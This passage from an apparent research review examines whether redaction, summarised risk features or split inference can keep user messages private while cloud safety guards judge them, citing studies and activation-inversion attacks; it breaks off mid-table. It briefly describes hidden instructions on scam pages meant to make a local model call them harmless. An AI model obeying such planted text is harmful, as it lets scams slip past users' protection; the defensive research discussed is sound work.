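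This weakness would matter more in a safety check that sends doubtful cases to the cloud. The small model on the device would select which words the large model receives. The 15-year-old's message "I don't want to be here tomorrow" contains only ordinary words, and a word-based scorer might well discard "here" and "tomorrow". The cloud model couldn't correct the mistake, because it would never receive those words. This kind of filter probably works best on explicit harm, which the local model can already recognise.

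### Whether the writer stays hidden

The study's most striking privacy result is misleading. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained an attacker to identify a post's author from its text. On Twitter, the attacker's F1 score fell from 87.2% on the original tweets to 11.2% after Presidio inserted placeholders. But always naming the most prolific author would score 69.6%, so the 11.2% overstates how well the placeholders hide authorship.

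This is because the researchers trained the attacker only on unredacted text. The altered posts apparently caused it to make mistakes, but that doesn't make them anonymous. A real attacker could run the same public tool over old posts and train on the result.

A second, more informative measure is how often a post's author can be identified from its embedding, the vector the classifier computes before it decides. The researchers trained a simple model to do this. On the smaller Reddit set, it was right 39.8% of the time with original text, 39.0% with Presidio's placeholders and 22.7% with the full heavier version of AgnoSpeech. Always choosing the most common author would be right 8.2% of the time. On Twitter, the figures were 88.2%, 83.5% and 75.1%, against 53.1% for always choosing the most common author. A server that receives redacted text can compute such embeddings itself, much as Pham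 and colleagues did in the attack described in the previous section.

### Classifiers trained on ordinary text

A company that runs a cloud guard may not want to retrain it for each redaction tool its users choose. The company would then need to know how well a model trained on ordinary messages judges text full of labels such as PERSON_1.

The Reddit experiment is closer to this situation than it first seems. Its classifiers trained on about 22,000 comments, and the researchers apparently altered only those by the selected authors. For the smaller set, that would be around 900 training comments, or 4%, so these classifiers saw some placeholders but mostly unaltered text. On Twitter, about two-thirds of the training tweets would have been redacted.

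In *Cloaked Classifiers*, Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test on online radicalisation by training a classifier only on original posts and testing it on redacted ones. The classifier rated how strongly each post called for action, on a five-level scale. In English, it scored 64.6% on the original test posts, 62.6% to 63.4% on versions with entities deleted or replaced by placeholders, and 65.2% on versions with realistic substitutes that the researchers chose by hand. In French, no version scored noticeably below the original. Scores varied by two points or more between training runs, so the small English loss could be noise.

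People did the redaction in that study, and they made exceptions that an automatic tool might not. They left public figures and most organisations in place, partly so that the model could use information about them from its training. When they disguised the name of a radical group in a username, they tried to keep its meaning. The result shows that careful redaction does little harm, but a tool that masks every organisation may do more.

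Results from law and medicine are similar. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. Redacting the test documents, which contained 86 private entities on average, lowered F1 by at most three points, or at most two with typed labels. But these documents run to about 2,000 tokens, so they have plenty of other evidence, whereas a one-line message to an assistant may have none.

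In the same study, the recogniser labelled the age in "a 54-year-old female" as a date, so the text became "a [DATE] female". If this happened to the girl's message, it would begin "I'm [DATE]", and the guard could no longer detect that she is a minor.

*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, includes a deployed guard that uses Presidio to replace names, addresses and organisations before filtering. The paper reports that the guard cuts unsafe or policy-violating replies by an order of magnitude and keeps 94% helpfulness on harmless queries. It does not compare these results with the same guard's results on unredacted text, so the effect of redaction is unknown.

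### Large language models and placeholders

Many guards are fine-tuned language models, so how general language models handle placeholders is also relevant. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, in original and anonymised form. The anonymisation tool replaces each entity with a numbered label. The models date from around 2024, and none of the benchmarks tests safety judgments.

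| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o mini, original → anonymised | Qwen2.5-72B, original → anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| MedQA | Medical questions | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| RGB | Answering from supplied documents | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 |

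Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 6.9 points across the eleven benchmarks, the largest drop of the five models. Without RGB, its average loss is about 3 points. RGB often requires the model to find specific facts in a document, whereas a safety model only has to return a verdict. EQ-Bench is probably the best match for messages from people in distress, and no model lost more than two points on it.

The type of replacement mattered more than in the hate-speech study. On MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 when all entities of the same kind shared a label, and 0.52 when a single mark replaced every entity. The passages in that benchmark mention about nine different entities, 67 times in total, so a model has to keep track of who is who. A guard has to do the same in a long conversation about abuse at home, and if every name becomes "[PERSON]", it may not be able to tell who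 is hurting whom.

Telling GPT-4o mini that details had been removed didn't help. Deußer and colleagues added a short or a long notice to the prompt, explaining the anonymisation and asking for the best possible answer, and the model's scores hardly changed on the three benchmarks they tried. Newer models might make better use of such a notice, but it can't restore missing information.

Some individual failures would be serious in a safety check. In one medical question, the anonymiser replaced "his wife" with an invented woman's name, which removed the relationship. In another, it replaced two exchange rates with labels, and the model concluded that the euro had fallen when it had risen. A guard would have the same trouble judging "Is it dangerous to take AMOUNT_1 of these?" because the dose is hidden.

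### Suicide risk in an anonymised voice

A spoken message identifies its speaker even if it contains no names. *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents describing themselves. Clinical interviews had identified 53.4% of them as at risk of suicide. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter speech model to predict the interview result from either the original recordings or versions with a disguised voice.

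The model was right 70.2% of the time on original speech. Converting each recording to another teenager's voice while keeping its melody lowered this to 68.0%. Transcribing the speech and having a synthetic voice read it out lowered it to 65.8%. Averaging the predictions from these two versions gave 69.2%. Other methods did worse. Both voice changes disguised the speakers well, since a speaker-recognition system did no better than chance at matching the altered voices to the originals.

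The test is too small to establish that the combined result is close to the original, as Cui and colleagues describe it. A tenth of the recordings is about 122 people, so one person changes the accuracy by 0.8 points. None of the three differences was statistically significant, but a sample that small could easily miss a real loss of several points. The 69.2% also comes from two models together, while the result for the original speech comes from one. Disguising a voice doesn't hide what the person said, so these recordings would still need redaction. The lower score for the transcribed version suggests that some of the evidence is in how people speak, which a device that sends only a transcript would lose.

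### Which verdicts depend on which details

The details that are safe to remove differ between harms, so a developer can't identify them from a single average. The table lists the details that seem most likely to decide each verdict. It is an interpretation, since no study has tested most of these cases.

| Kind of harm | Details that can change the verdict | What the reduced text should keep |
|---|---|---|
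| Self-harm disclosure | Means at hand, timing, age | The means, "within a day", "under 18" |
| Stalking or a threat to one person | Relationship, a specific target, a known address | "My ex, PERSON_1", ADDRESS_1 |
| Hate speech | The group under attack | The name of the group |
| Threat to a place | The kind of place | SCHOOL_1, not LOCATION_1 |
| Sexual content | The ages of the people in it | "Under 18" or "adult" |
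| Advice that is dangerous for some people | The user's health or history | The relevant condition |
| False claims or impersonation | Whether the person is a public figure | A public figure's name |
| Weapons, drugs or malware | The substance or software | Its name |

If a tool removes the age and the timing from the girl's message along with her mother's name, the guard receives: "I'm [DATE]. I've got my mum PERSON_1's pills in front of me and I don't want to be here [DATE]." The pills still suggest danger, but the message is missing two facts that should affect how urgently the assistant responds. Without the mention of pills, "I don't want to be here [DATE]" could be about a party she doesn't want to attend.

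In the man's request about Laura Finch, an anonymiser might replace both "my ex" and her name with a single placeholder, as happened with "his wife" in the medical question. The guard would then receive "PERSON_1 has moved to ADDRESS_1. How can I find out when she's home alone?" A son worried about his elderly mother could write the same thing.

Whether a post is hate speech depends on whom it targets, a detail that many privacy tools treat as sensitive. Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, masked the names of target groups in a classifier's training data. Overall accuracy hardly changed at their best setting (69.4%, against 68.9% without masking), but the classifier got worse at separating hateful from harmless posts about the same group. In their example, a post that calls its target extremely irritating and adds "we must get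 rid of them" is hate speech if it refers to Muslims but harmless if it refers to mosquitoes. A placeholder such as GROUP_1 would show that the target is a group of people, but not whether it is an ethnic group or a rival football team.

Similarly, "I'm taking my rifle to LOCATION_1 on Monday" could refer to a shooting range or a school, so the guard needs the kind of place but not its name. Public figures are an exception because a language model can already identify them by name. Asking for a president's official address is harmless, but asking for a private person's address may not be, and replacing either name with PERSON_1 hides the difference.

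Requests about weapons or malware seldom depend on personal details, so redacting those details should have little effect on how a safety model judges them. But the model may judge wrongly if the recogniser masks too much. Deußer and colleagues found that their tool had treated three classes of protein as products and replaced them with labels. If the same mistake turned a request into "How do I make PRODUCT_1 at home?", a safety model could not tell whether the user was asking about soap or a nerve agent.

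Some requests are dangerous only for certain people. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives the example of asking how long a person can go without eating, which is unsafe to answer if the user has an eating disorder. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on replies to questions about health and money. A judge model rated the replies about 5 out of 7 for safety without any information about the user, but rated the same replies about 3 when given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. Adding up to five personal details to the question didn't fully close the gap. The researchers didn't check the ratings systematically against human experts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Still, a guard may need more personal information than the user typed to check replies to vulnerable users, and redaction would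 remove some of the information it has.

In most of these cases the verdict depends on a detail's category, not its exact value, so a tool could replace the value and keep the category. Which types of detail a tool removes may therefore matter more for safety than how accurately it recognises them. A tool that removes only direct identifiers, such as OpenAI's filter, keeps most of the details that decide the verdict. One that also removes health, ethnicity and age protects the user's privacy better but removes much of what the safety model needs.

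### A test that would settle it

The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers would give the same guard, without retraining, several versions of the same message and compare its verdicts. Four comparisons would separate the possible causes of an error:

| Versions to compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Original and realistic substitutes | The guard reacts to particular names or values |
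| Realistic substitutes and placeholders | Bracketed labels confuse the guard |
| Placeholders and deletion | The guard needs to know that a detail was there |
| Redaction by hand and by a tool | The tool removes too much or too little |

Existing safety benchmarks would be a poor source of test messages. Many of their prompts are jailbreaks or general requests for dangerous information, which probably contain few personal details, so redaction would leave them almost unchanged. The test needs messages like the two examples, labeled by people for each kind of harm, with clinicians labeling the self-harm cases. It should also include pairs of messages that differ in only one detail, such as an age of 15 or 25. If the guard gives the two originals different verdicts but gives the redacted versions the same verdict, redaction removed a detail the guard needed.

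The human labels are essential because guards make many mistakes on full text. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guards on 13 safety and security datasets. On average across the datasets, Qwen3Guard 8B missed 46% of the inputs it should have flagged, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B missed 49% and Granite Guardian 3.1 2B missed 59%.

Paired messages also make small effects easier to detect, because only the verdicts that change matter. Let b be the number of harmful messages that the guard catches in full but misses after redaction, and c the number for which the opposite happens. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, calculates

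z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

If redaction caused 40 new misses and corrected 15 old ones, z would be 25 ÷ √55, or about 3.4, and a value above 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance. To rule out a large loss, researchers would need about 300 messages for each kind of harm. If the guard caught 300 harmful messages when it saw the full text and still caught all of them after redaction, the true loss would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Researchers would need to count harmless messages separately.

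The test would need little computing time. Running 1,000 messages, each in five versions, through three guards requires 15,000 verdicts, which would take about ten minutes at the 39 milliseconds quoted earlier for a 4-billion-parameter guard. Most of the work would be writing and labelling the messages, since real disclosures are too private to publish.

The test should also include a guard small enough to run on a phone, and give it the full text. Suppose this guard catches 85 of 100 disclosures, while the large cloud guard catches 90 from the full text but only 83 after redaction. Keeping the message on the device and using the small guard would then catch more disclosures than sending a redacted version to the cloud.

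## Can a summary or a list of risk features stand in for the text?

Redaction removes parts of a message but still sends most of the user's words to the server. With abstraction, the cloud model assesses the local model's description of the request instead. It can correct some of the local model's mistakes, but it can't recover details the local model left out.

### Three ways to restate a request

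The local model can send a rewording, a short summary, or a record of risk features with the same fields for every request. The two example requests might become:

| Kind | The girl's message | The man's request |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "I'm under 18. I've got a parent's pills in front of me and I don't want to be here tomorrow." | "A former partner has moved, and I know her new address. How can I find out when she's home alone?" |
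| Summary | "A teenager with access to medication expresses suicidal thoughts." | "A user asks about a former partner's routine at her new home." |
| Risk features | Category: self-harm. Severity: high. Minor: yes. Other person targeted: no. Means at hand: yes. Timing: within a day. | Category: stalking. Severity: high. Minor: unknown. Other person targeted: yes. Means at hand: unknown. Timing: not given. |

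The rewordings remove little that a safety model needs. They hide whether the girl is 13 or 17, but the server still receives her intent in her own words.

The summaries lose more. The first omits "tomorrow", and its phrase "access to medication" describes almost everyone. The second omits that the man wants to know when Laura Finch is alone, so it would also fit someone arranging to return her furniture. A better local model might have kept both details, but the server cannot detect that they are missing.

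The record keeps the girl's timing because it has a field for it. It has no field for a known address, so the server receives nothing to show that the man could go there today. The record also replaces the evidence with a conclusion. If the local model had labeled the request "relationship advice" instead of "stalking", the cloud model would have no original text to check the label against.

In return, the record hides much more. With eight categories and three severities, it can take 1,296 values, so each record gives the server at most about 10.3 bits of information (log₂ 1,296). No field can hold a name or address. But one of those values means that a minor is at high risk of self-harm within a day, and the server can link it to the account that sent it.

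### What the cloud model can't recover

If the man's request and the harmless one about furniture produce the same summary, the cloud model receives identical text and cannot tell the two requests apart, however capable it is. In the notation of the first section, if r(x₁) = r(x₂), then f(r(x₁)) = f(r(x₂)). If the model's answers vary at random, it is still equally likely to flag either request.

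Information theory has a general version of this limit, called the data-processing inequality. Let D be whether the request is really dangerous, X the request, Z what the device sends, and V the cloud model's verdict. Each depends only on the one before it:

D → X → Z → V

Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures in bits how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. The inequality is

I(D;V) ≤ I(D;Z) ≤ I(D;X)

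The verdict can't contain more information about the danger than the summary, and the summary can't contain more than the request. The same limit applies to redaction and to AgnoSpeech, the tool from the previous section that drops low-scoring words.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A local extractor flags 80 of these and 500 harmless requests, and sends the same record, "no concern", for the other 9,420. If the cloud model treats that record as safe, the combined system catches at most 80% of the dangerous requests. If it treats the record as unsafe, it catches the remaining 20 but raises 9,400 more false alarms. Flagging a random tenth of those 9,420 requests would, on average, catch two more dangerous requests and raise 940 more false alarms.

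The same example looks even worse when measured in bits. Before the device sends anything, the uncertainty about whether a request is dangerous is 0.081 bits. A yes-or-no flag from this extractor removes 0.027 bits, about a third.

### What the cloud model can still add

The 80% cap depends on all unflagged requests looking alike. If the device sends a filled-in record for every request, some of the 20 missed cases may stand out. A record might rate the severity as low but also show that a minor is involved, the means are at hand and the time is within a day. A cloud model could learn that this combination is dangerous even though the local model underrated it.

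The cloud model can also reduce the 500 false alarms. If the flagged records contain enough detail for it to dismiss 450 of them, but it also wrongly dismisses four real cases, recall falls from 80% to 76% and the share of flags that are correct rises from 14% to 60%.

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) separates these two jobs but doesn't divide them between a device and a server. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the purpose, list the harms and benefits that could follow if an assistant complied with a prompt. Each harmful effect has a category of action, a likelihood, a severity and a label for whether it is immediate. A separate formula with 28 adjustable weights multiplies the weights for each effect and adds up the results, with benefits counting against harms.

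The researchers set the weights using 500 labelled prompts. On public benchmarks of unsafe prompts, the system's average F1 was 0.81, while the existing moderation systems they compared it with scored below 0.72. This is good evidence that a structured record can support an accurate verdict. The formula doesn't use the names of the people affected or any of the prompt's wording, so a device could in principle send only counts of each kind of effect.

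Keeping the weights on the server would also let a company change its policy without updating every phone. It could, for example, give sexual content more weight in an app for children.

But the record is far longer than the one in the table. The training data contained 18.5 million features for 18,901 prompts, or nearly 1,000 per prompt, and a phone would take a long time to write that many. Li and colleagues tested whether a prompt would be unsafe to answer, not whether its writer was in danger.

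### Which of the two models should be larger

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each model contributes when a small one summarises a text and a large one answers questions from the summary. On questions about long, synthetic patient records, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 summariser with a 7-billion-parameter one made the answers 1.6 times as accurate. Increasing the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12%, and by at most 1% on financial reports.

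In 36% of the summariser's mistakes, the summary contained a wrong answer. In 33% it contained no answer, and in 30% it left out part of what the larger model needed. A cloud safety model might detect that a summary is too vague to judge, but it would have more trouble detecting that a clear summary is wrong.

These tests used long documents, where a summary also removes distractions. With summarisers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the patient records was four percentage points higher than when GPT-4o read the originals. A safety check on a one-line message probably wouldn't gain accuracy, because there is little to cut. The finding that the summariser limits the result is more likely to carry over to safety checks, since we would expect it from the data-processing inequality.

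He and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between each summary and its source. Their method compares how likely a model is to write the summary from its real source and from other texts. Higher values were associated with more accurate answers, but a high value also means that the summary points clearly to one text. To protect privacy, a device needs a summary that contains a lot of information about the danger and little about anything else, and this measure doesn't separate the two kinds of information.

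### Rewording until several people fit

A rewording protects someone only if the details that remain could describe other people too. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) describes a gateway that checks for this. The gateway's standard is the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder" test, which a text fails if a competent person with access to public information could work out who it is about.

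The gateway gives a language model a written codebook based on European data protection law and German trade-secret law. The model then takes four steps:

1. It removes sensitive details that the request doesn't need.
2. It replaces names and confidential details with consistent inventions.
3. It makes other details more general, so that "TU Berlin" becomes "a German technical university".
4. It deletes anything that still points to fewer than five people or organisations.

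It then rechecks the whole text for combinations of details that could identify someone. The threshold of five relies on the model's own estimate of how many people fit those details.

The gateway may leave a medical condition in place as long as readers can't tell whose it is. This suits a safety check, which depends on whether someone is suicidal, not on who they are. Inventing details in the second step is riskier. If a user asked how many tablets of a particular painkiller are dangerous, and the gateway substituted another drug, the cloud model would assess the dose for the wrong drug. Grötzner and Tippe didn't test this because they excluded harmful requests from their scope.

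Their main result is that the gateway neutralised 90% of the risk from trade secrets that only the context reveals, while Presidio neutralised 3%. The evidence for these figures is thin, since the 127 test prompts contained only 13 such secrets. The percentages fit an average of two sets of labels, with the gateway removing 12 of 13 secrets in one and 14 of 16 in the other, so a single secret could change the result by several points. The gateway was also compared only with Presidio, whose standard settings aren't designed to find trade secrets.

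The "local" model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large cloud model that stood in for a future local one. Grötzner and Tippe first tried three Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card. These models had a reliability score of about zero, no better than guessing, when they had to recognise health data and similar details from context. The study therefore shows that the codebook works with a strong model but doesn't establish that a phone can use it, though newer small models may do better.

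The abstract also gives a correlation of 0.985 between the number of reasoning tokens and how well the gateway removes private details, but the analysis in the paper correlates reasoning tokens with delay. A model writes its tokens one after another, so longer reasoning takes more time almost by definition. The figure is not evidence that longer reasoning protects privacy better.

A third claim is that strong privacy and high usefulness are incompatible in technical subjects. On 25 synthetic prompts full of personal details, human reviewers found that the gateway had removed information critical to the answer in 28% of cases, compared with 16% for Presidio. On 27 harder prompts, mostly long personal narratives, the gateway did better, with 15% compared with Presidio's 41%.

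The paper's main example is a user who reports error code ACT_005 in a photo editor. The gateway changed the editor's name, which made the code meaningless. But the name of a commercial product identifies almost nobody, and Grötzner and Tippe describe the failure as an error of prioritisation. A better substitution could have kept the name and hidden the licence key. It is harder to hide identifying details without losing meaning when the safety model has to judge those details, as with a threat against a named politician.

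### Changing the life story but keeping the symptoms

*Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) describes a tool meant to change the identifying events in psychiatric case histories without changing the diagnosis. The tool uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to turn each history into a graph of diagnoses, symptoms, treatments and earlier illnesses. Links in the graph record, for example, which diagnosis each treatment was for. The graph gives times as the number of days before or after the clinic visit.

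The tool then rewrites the situation, thoughts, emotions and behaviour around each symptom. It also changes the patient's age, job and test results within limits, and writes a new history from the altered graph.

Those limits are probably the most useful part for a safety check. If a diagnosis applies only to adults, the tool can't turn the patient into a child. It also keeps the urgency of the visit fixed while changing the surrounding story. A version for safety checks could keep every minor's age under 18, which the random noise that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add to ages doesn't guarantee. It could also keep the means and the timing fixed, storing "tomorrow" as one day after the message.

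Five psychiatrists rated how easily someone who knew the patient could recognise the rewritten cases, from 1 (no risk) to 5 (very high risk). The average was 1.54 for Anonpsy and 2.80 for versions that the same model rewrote without a graph. Two of the psychiatrists still worried about one case because it involved Lyme disease, a rare diagnosis in that setting, which made the case memorable.

The evidence that the clinical content survives is mixed:

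| Version | Match with true diagnoses, psychiatrists (10 cases) | Match with true diagnoses, GPT-5 (90 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.725 | 0.644 |
| Rewritten without a graph | 0.743 | 0.662 |
| Anonpsy | 0.719 | 0.567 |

The psychiatrists did about equally well with all three versions, but GPT-5 did worse with Anonpsy's version. Lim and Kim found no significant difference between any two versions and conclude that the tool preserves the information needed for a diagnosis. That conclusion is too strong, because their test across all three GPT-5 results was highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with the pairwise comparisons.

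The tool also received the correct diagnoses with each case and built the graph around them, an advantage a safety check wouldn't have. A device checking whether a message is dangerous doesn't have the answer in advance, so it would be less reliable at choosing which details to keep. The cases came from a textbook and had complete, orderly histories. The model ran on four graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

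### Scam signals in Chrome and Edge

Google Chrome already uses risk features to detect tech support scams, as Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) explain in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*. Scammers try to convince people that their computer has a virus, often with a full-screen warning that blocks the keyboard. When a page shows a typical sign of such a scam, such as a request to lock the keyboard, Chrome passes the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a model that runs on the user's device. The model extracts signals such as the page's intent, and Chrome sends these to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. Safe Browsing combines them with information it already has about the site to determine whether Chrome should show a warning.

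Chrome sends the signals only for users who have chosen Enhanced Protection. Privacy is one benefit of the design, but Bawa and colleagues give other reasons for running the model locally. The average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so Google's crawlers may never visit it. Some sites also show a harmless page to crawlers and a scam to users.

Microsoft's Edge browser sends even less. According to Microsoft's *Scareware blocker*, a local model looks for full-screen scams, and when it finds one, the browser exits full screen, silences the audio and warns the user. *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability* (2025) describes a sensor that then alerts SmartScreen, Microsoft's cloud service, without sending screenshots or any data that SmartScreen doesn't already receive. The alert adds little more than a single flag, but it can help SmartScreen confirm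 a scam and block it for other users.

Neither company reports how its verdicts compare with those of a cloud model that read the whole page. Their examples are also easier to judge than a private message. A scam site may appear on thousands of screens, so the server can combine many reports with its own records. This extra information is outside the chain D → X → Z → V, so the cloud's verdict can be better than one based on the local signals alone. For the girl's message, the server might have earlier conversations from the same account, but using them would give up some of the privacy the summary was meant to protect.

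Text can also manipulate the local model. A scam page could contain hidden instructions to describe it as harmless, and Bawa and colleagues say that Google is studying defences against this. A user could put similar instructions in a request, or alter the app so that it sends a false summary.

### The cost of writing a summary

The cloud check can't start until the local model has finished writing, unless a classifier that doesn't write text fills in the record on the device. Agyemang and colleagues' rephrasing took about two seconds. Grötzner and Tippe's gateway took 14.2 seconds on average, and between 3.7 and 48 seconds for individual prompts, even though its model ran in Google's data centres. That model wrote about 1,000 reasoning tokens for an ordinary prompt and 2,000 for a difficult one.

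The time a phone takes depends more on the number of tokens it writes than on the kind of abstraction. At an assumed speed of 20 tokens per second, a compact record of 20 tokens takes one second and a rewording of 40 tokens takes two. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens first would add 50 seconds.

A larger local model doesn't always need much more computation, because it may write less. In He and colleagues' tests on patient records, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used only 1.3% more computation per summary than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model still needs more memory, since its parameters alone take up about 3.5 gigabytes even at four bits each.

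Chrome limits the load on the device by running its model only after a trigger, in the background, with caps on how much it can use the graphics processor. Google gives no figures for the delay or the battery use. An assistant could also run its check in the background while it prepares an answer, but it would have to hold back the answer until the result arrived. Nobody appears to have measured how much battery a phone would use to summarise every request.

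## Does split inference hide the request from the server?

In split inference, the device sends the server activations instead of text. These activations preserve almost everything in the text, and a server that knows the device's part of the model can usually turn them back into words. Unlike a summary, which can leave out the detail that decides the verdict, split inference still lets the large model process every word of the request.

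### How the device and the server divide the work

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each vector separately.

In split inference, the device holds the embedding table and the first few blocks. It runs the request through them and sends the server one vector per token. The server runs the remaining blocks and computes the verdict. If C is the device's part of the safety model f, and S is the server's part, then for a request x:

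f(x) = S(C(x))

Splitting moves part of the computation without changing it. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025) notes that, for image models, the output matches the unsplit model's unless someone changes the weights. A guard should therefore give the same verdict on the 15-year-old's message as it would if the server received the readable text, except perhaps in a borderline case where the two machines round numbers differently. However, the server computes the verdict and therefore learns it.

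The main cost of an undefended split is the upload. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, split Mistral 7B between a desktop computer and a cloud server. Each of that model's vectors has 4,096 numbers, and the system sent each number as 2 bytes. A 100-token request then takes

100 × 4,096 × 2 = 819,200 bytes

or about 0.8 megabytes, compared with roughly 400 bytes for the text itself. On a 10-megabit uplink, that takes about 0.7 seconds. Sending each number as one byte would halve the time, but the extra rounding could change some verdicts.

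A guard that reads the whole conversation needs more data. At the same precision, 2,000 tokens take up 16 megabytes, which would take 13 seconds to send on that uplink. But the device doesn't have to resend them all with each new message. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can keep its results for earlier messages. It can also keep its results for the guard's policy if the policy comes first in the prompt. Cunningham's server stores these results for each session and deletes them after five minutes of inactivity.

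### Working back from the vectors to the words

A server with a copy of the device's layers can test a guess about the request by running it through the copy and checking whether the same vectors come out. There are far too many possible requests to try them all, so the server guesses one token at a time. The first vector depends only on the first token, so the server tries tokens until one produces that vector, then keeps it and moves on to the second. With Mistral 7B's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a 100-token request takes at most about 3.2 million tries.

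This would fail if different requests could produce the same vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost never do. (A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.) Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chatbots, with smooth activation functions, randomly chosen starting weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps. If r(s) is the last token's vector for a prompt s, then with probability 1:

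s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

The proof treats the distance between r(s) and r(s′) as a function of the model's weights. Because the model is built from very smooth functions, that distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by showing how to construct weights that give the two prompts different representations. They then show that training doesn't move the weights into that small set.

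The theorem doesn't guarantee that the vectors differ by enough to notice, and a computer's rounding could erase small differences. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold for a match. Their search method, SipIt, recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small. The prompts were 20 tokens long, and recovering each one took an average of 28 seconds on a data-centre chip.

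Language models can be inverted only over a restricted set of inputs, such as real text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that their components can map different inputs to the same output, so an artificial input that reproduces the activations may look nothing like the original. But a server operator trying to recover a request would be looking for real text. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company storing or transmitting activations is in effect handling the user's words and should have the same data-protection duties as if it held the text.

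### How much a server recovers in practice

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested a faster attack, ActInv, on models that ran their first five blocks on the device. Their server follows the protocol and knows all the weights. Instead of finding tokens one by one, it starts with random embeddings and adjusts them all at once to bring their output close to the received activations h:

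ĥ = the embeddings that minimise distance(C(ĥ), h)

The attack then replaces each embedding with the nearest one in the model's table and reads off the tokens. The researchers tested it on general questions, averaging 36 tokens, and patients' questions to doctors, averaging 112. Precision is the share of reconstructed tokens that are correct, and recall is the share of original tokens that the attack recovered.

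| Model | General questions, precision / recall (%) | Medical questions, precision / recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.8 / 98.5 | 99.8 / 98.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9 / 99.3 | 99.8 / 99.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.9 / 99.5 | 99.9 / 99.5 |
| Falcon3-1B | 95.7 / 92.3 | 96.8 / 92.1 |
| Falcon3-10B | 99.3 / 99.1 | 99.2 / 99.1 |

Larger models gave no extra protection, and both measures were above 98% for all six Qwen3 models. At that rate, the server would recover the girl's message almost word for word, including her mother's name.

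The evidence for the ActInv attack is its results rather than the injectivity theorem. Fan and Wang argue that the theorem guarantees perfect recovery under ideal conditions, but it covers only sequences of real tokens. ActInv searches through all the vectors in between, and *Language Model Memory* gives no such guarantee for those.

It is less certain how long the attack takes. Fan and Wang estimate 40 seconds for a 100-token request on one consumer graphics card, but they measured a speed of 0.2 seconds per token for every 100 steps, which gives about 400 seconds for the full 2,000 steps. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, the attack took 7.2 minutes per prompt. At that rate, reading a million requests would occupy 1,000 such cards for five days. Splitting may therefore discourage a company from reading everyone's messages, but it does little to protect one person whose messages a court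 has requested.

Attacks that need less computation weaken even that protection. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) attacked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, split after its sixth layer. It used public text to fit a linear formula that converts activations back to embeddings. Without any search, the formula recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages and all of them in synthetic clinical notes, which follow fixed templates and are easier to guess.

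Adding a search raised recovery on Wikipedia text to 94.2% of tokens, which left about two wrong tokens in the average 32-token passage. Only 13.7% of passages came out entirely correct, but this is little reassurance, since it is about what we would expect if each token had a 94.2% chance of being right (0.942³² ≈ 15%).

### Adding noise or removing numbers

The device can alter the activations before sending them, for example by adding random noise or by pruning, which sets the smallest numbers to zero. Fan and Wang tested both, along with their own defence, PriPert. They measured usefulness by having GPT-4o rate the model's answers from 0 to 4. The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B on general questions.

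| Change to the activations | Attack precision (%) | Attack recall (%) | Answer quality (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, variance 0.0001 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 3.16 |
| Noise, variance 0.1 | 94.5 | 86.8 | 2.64 |
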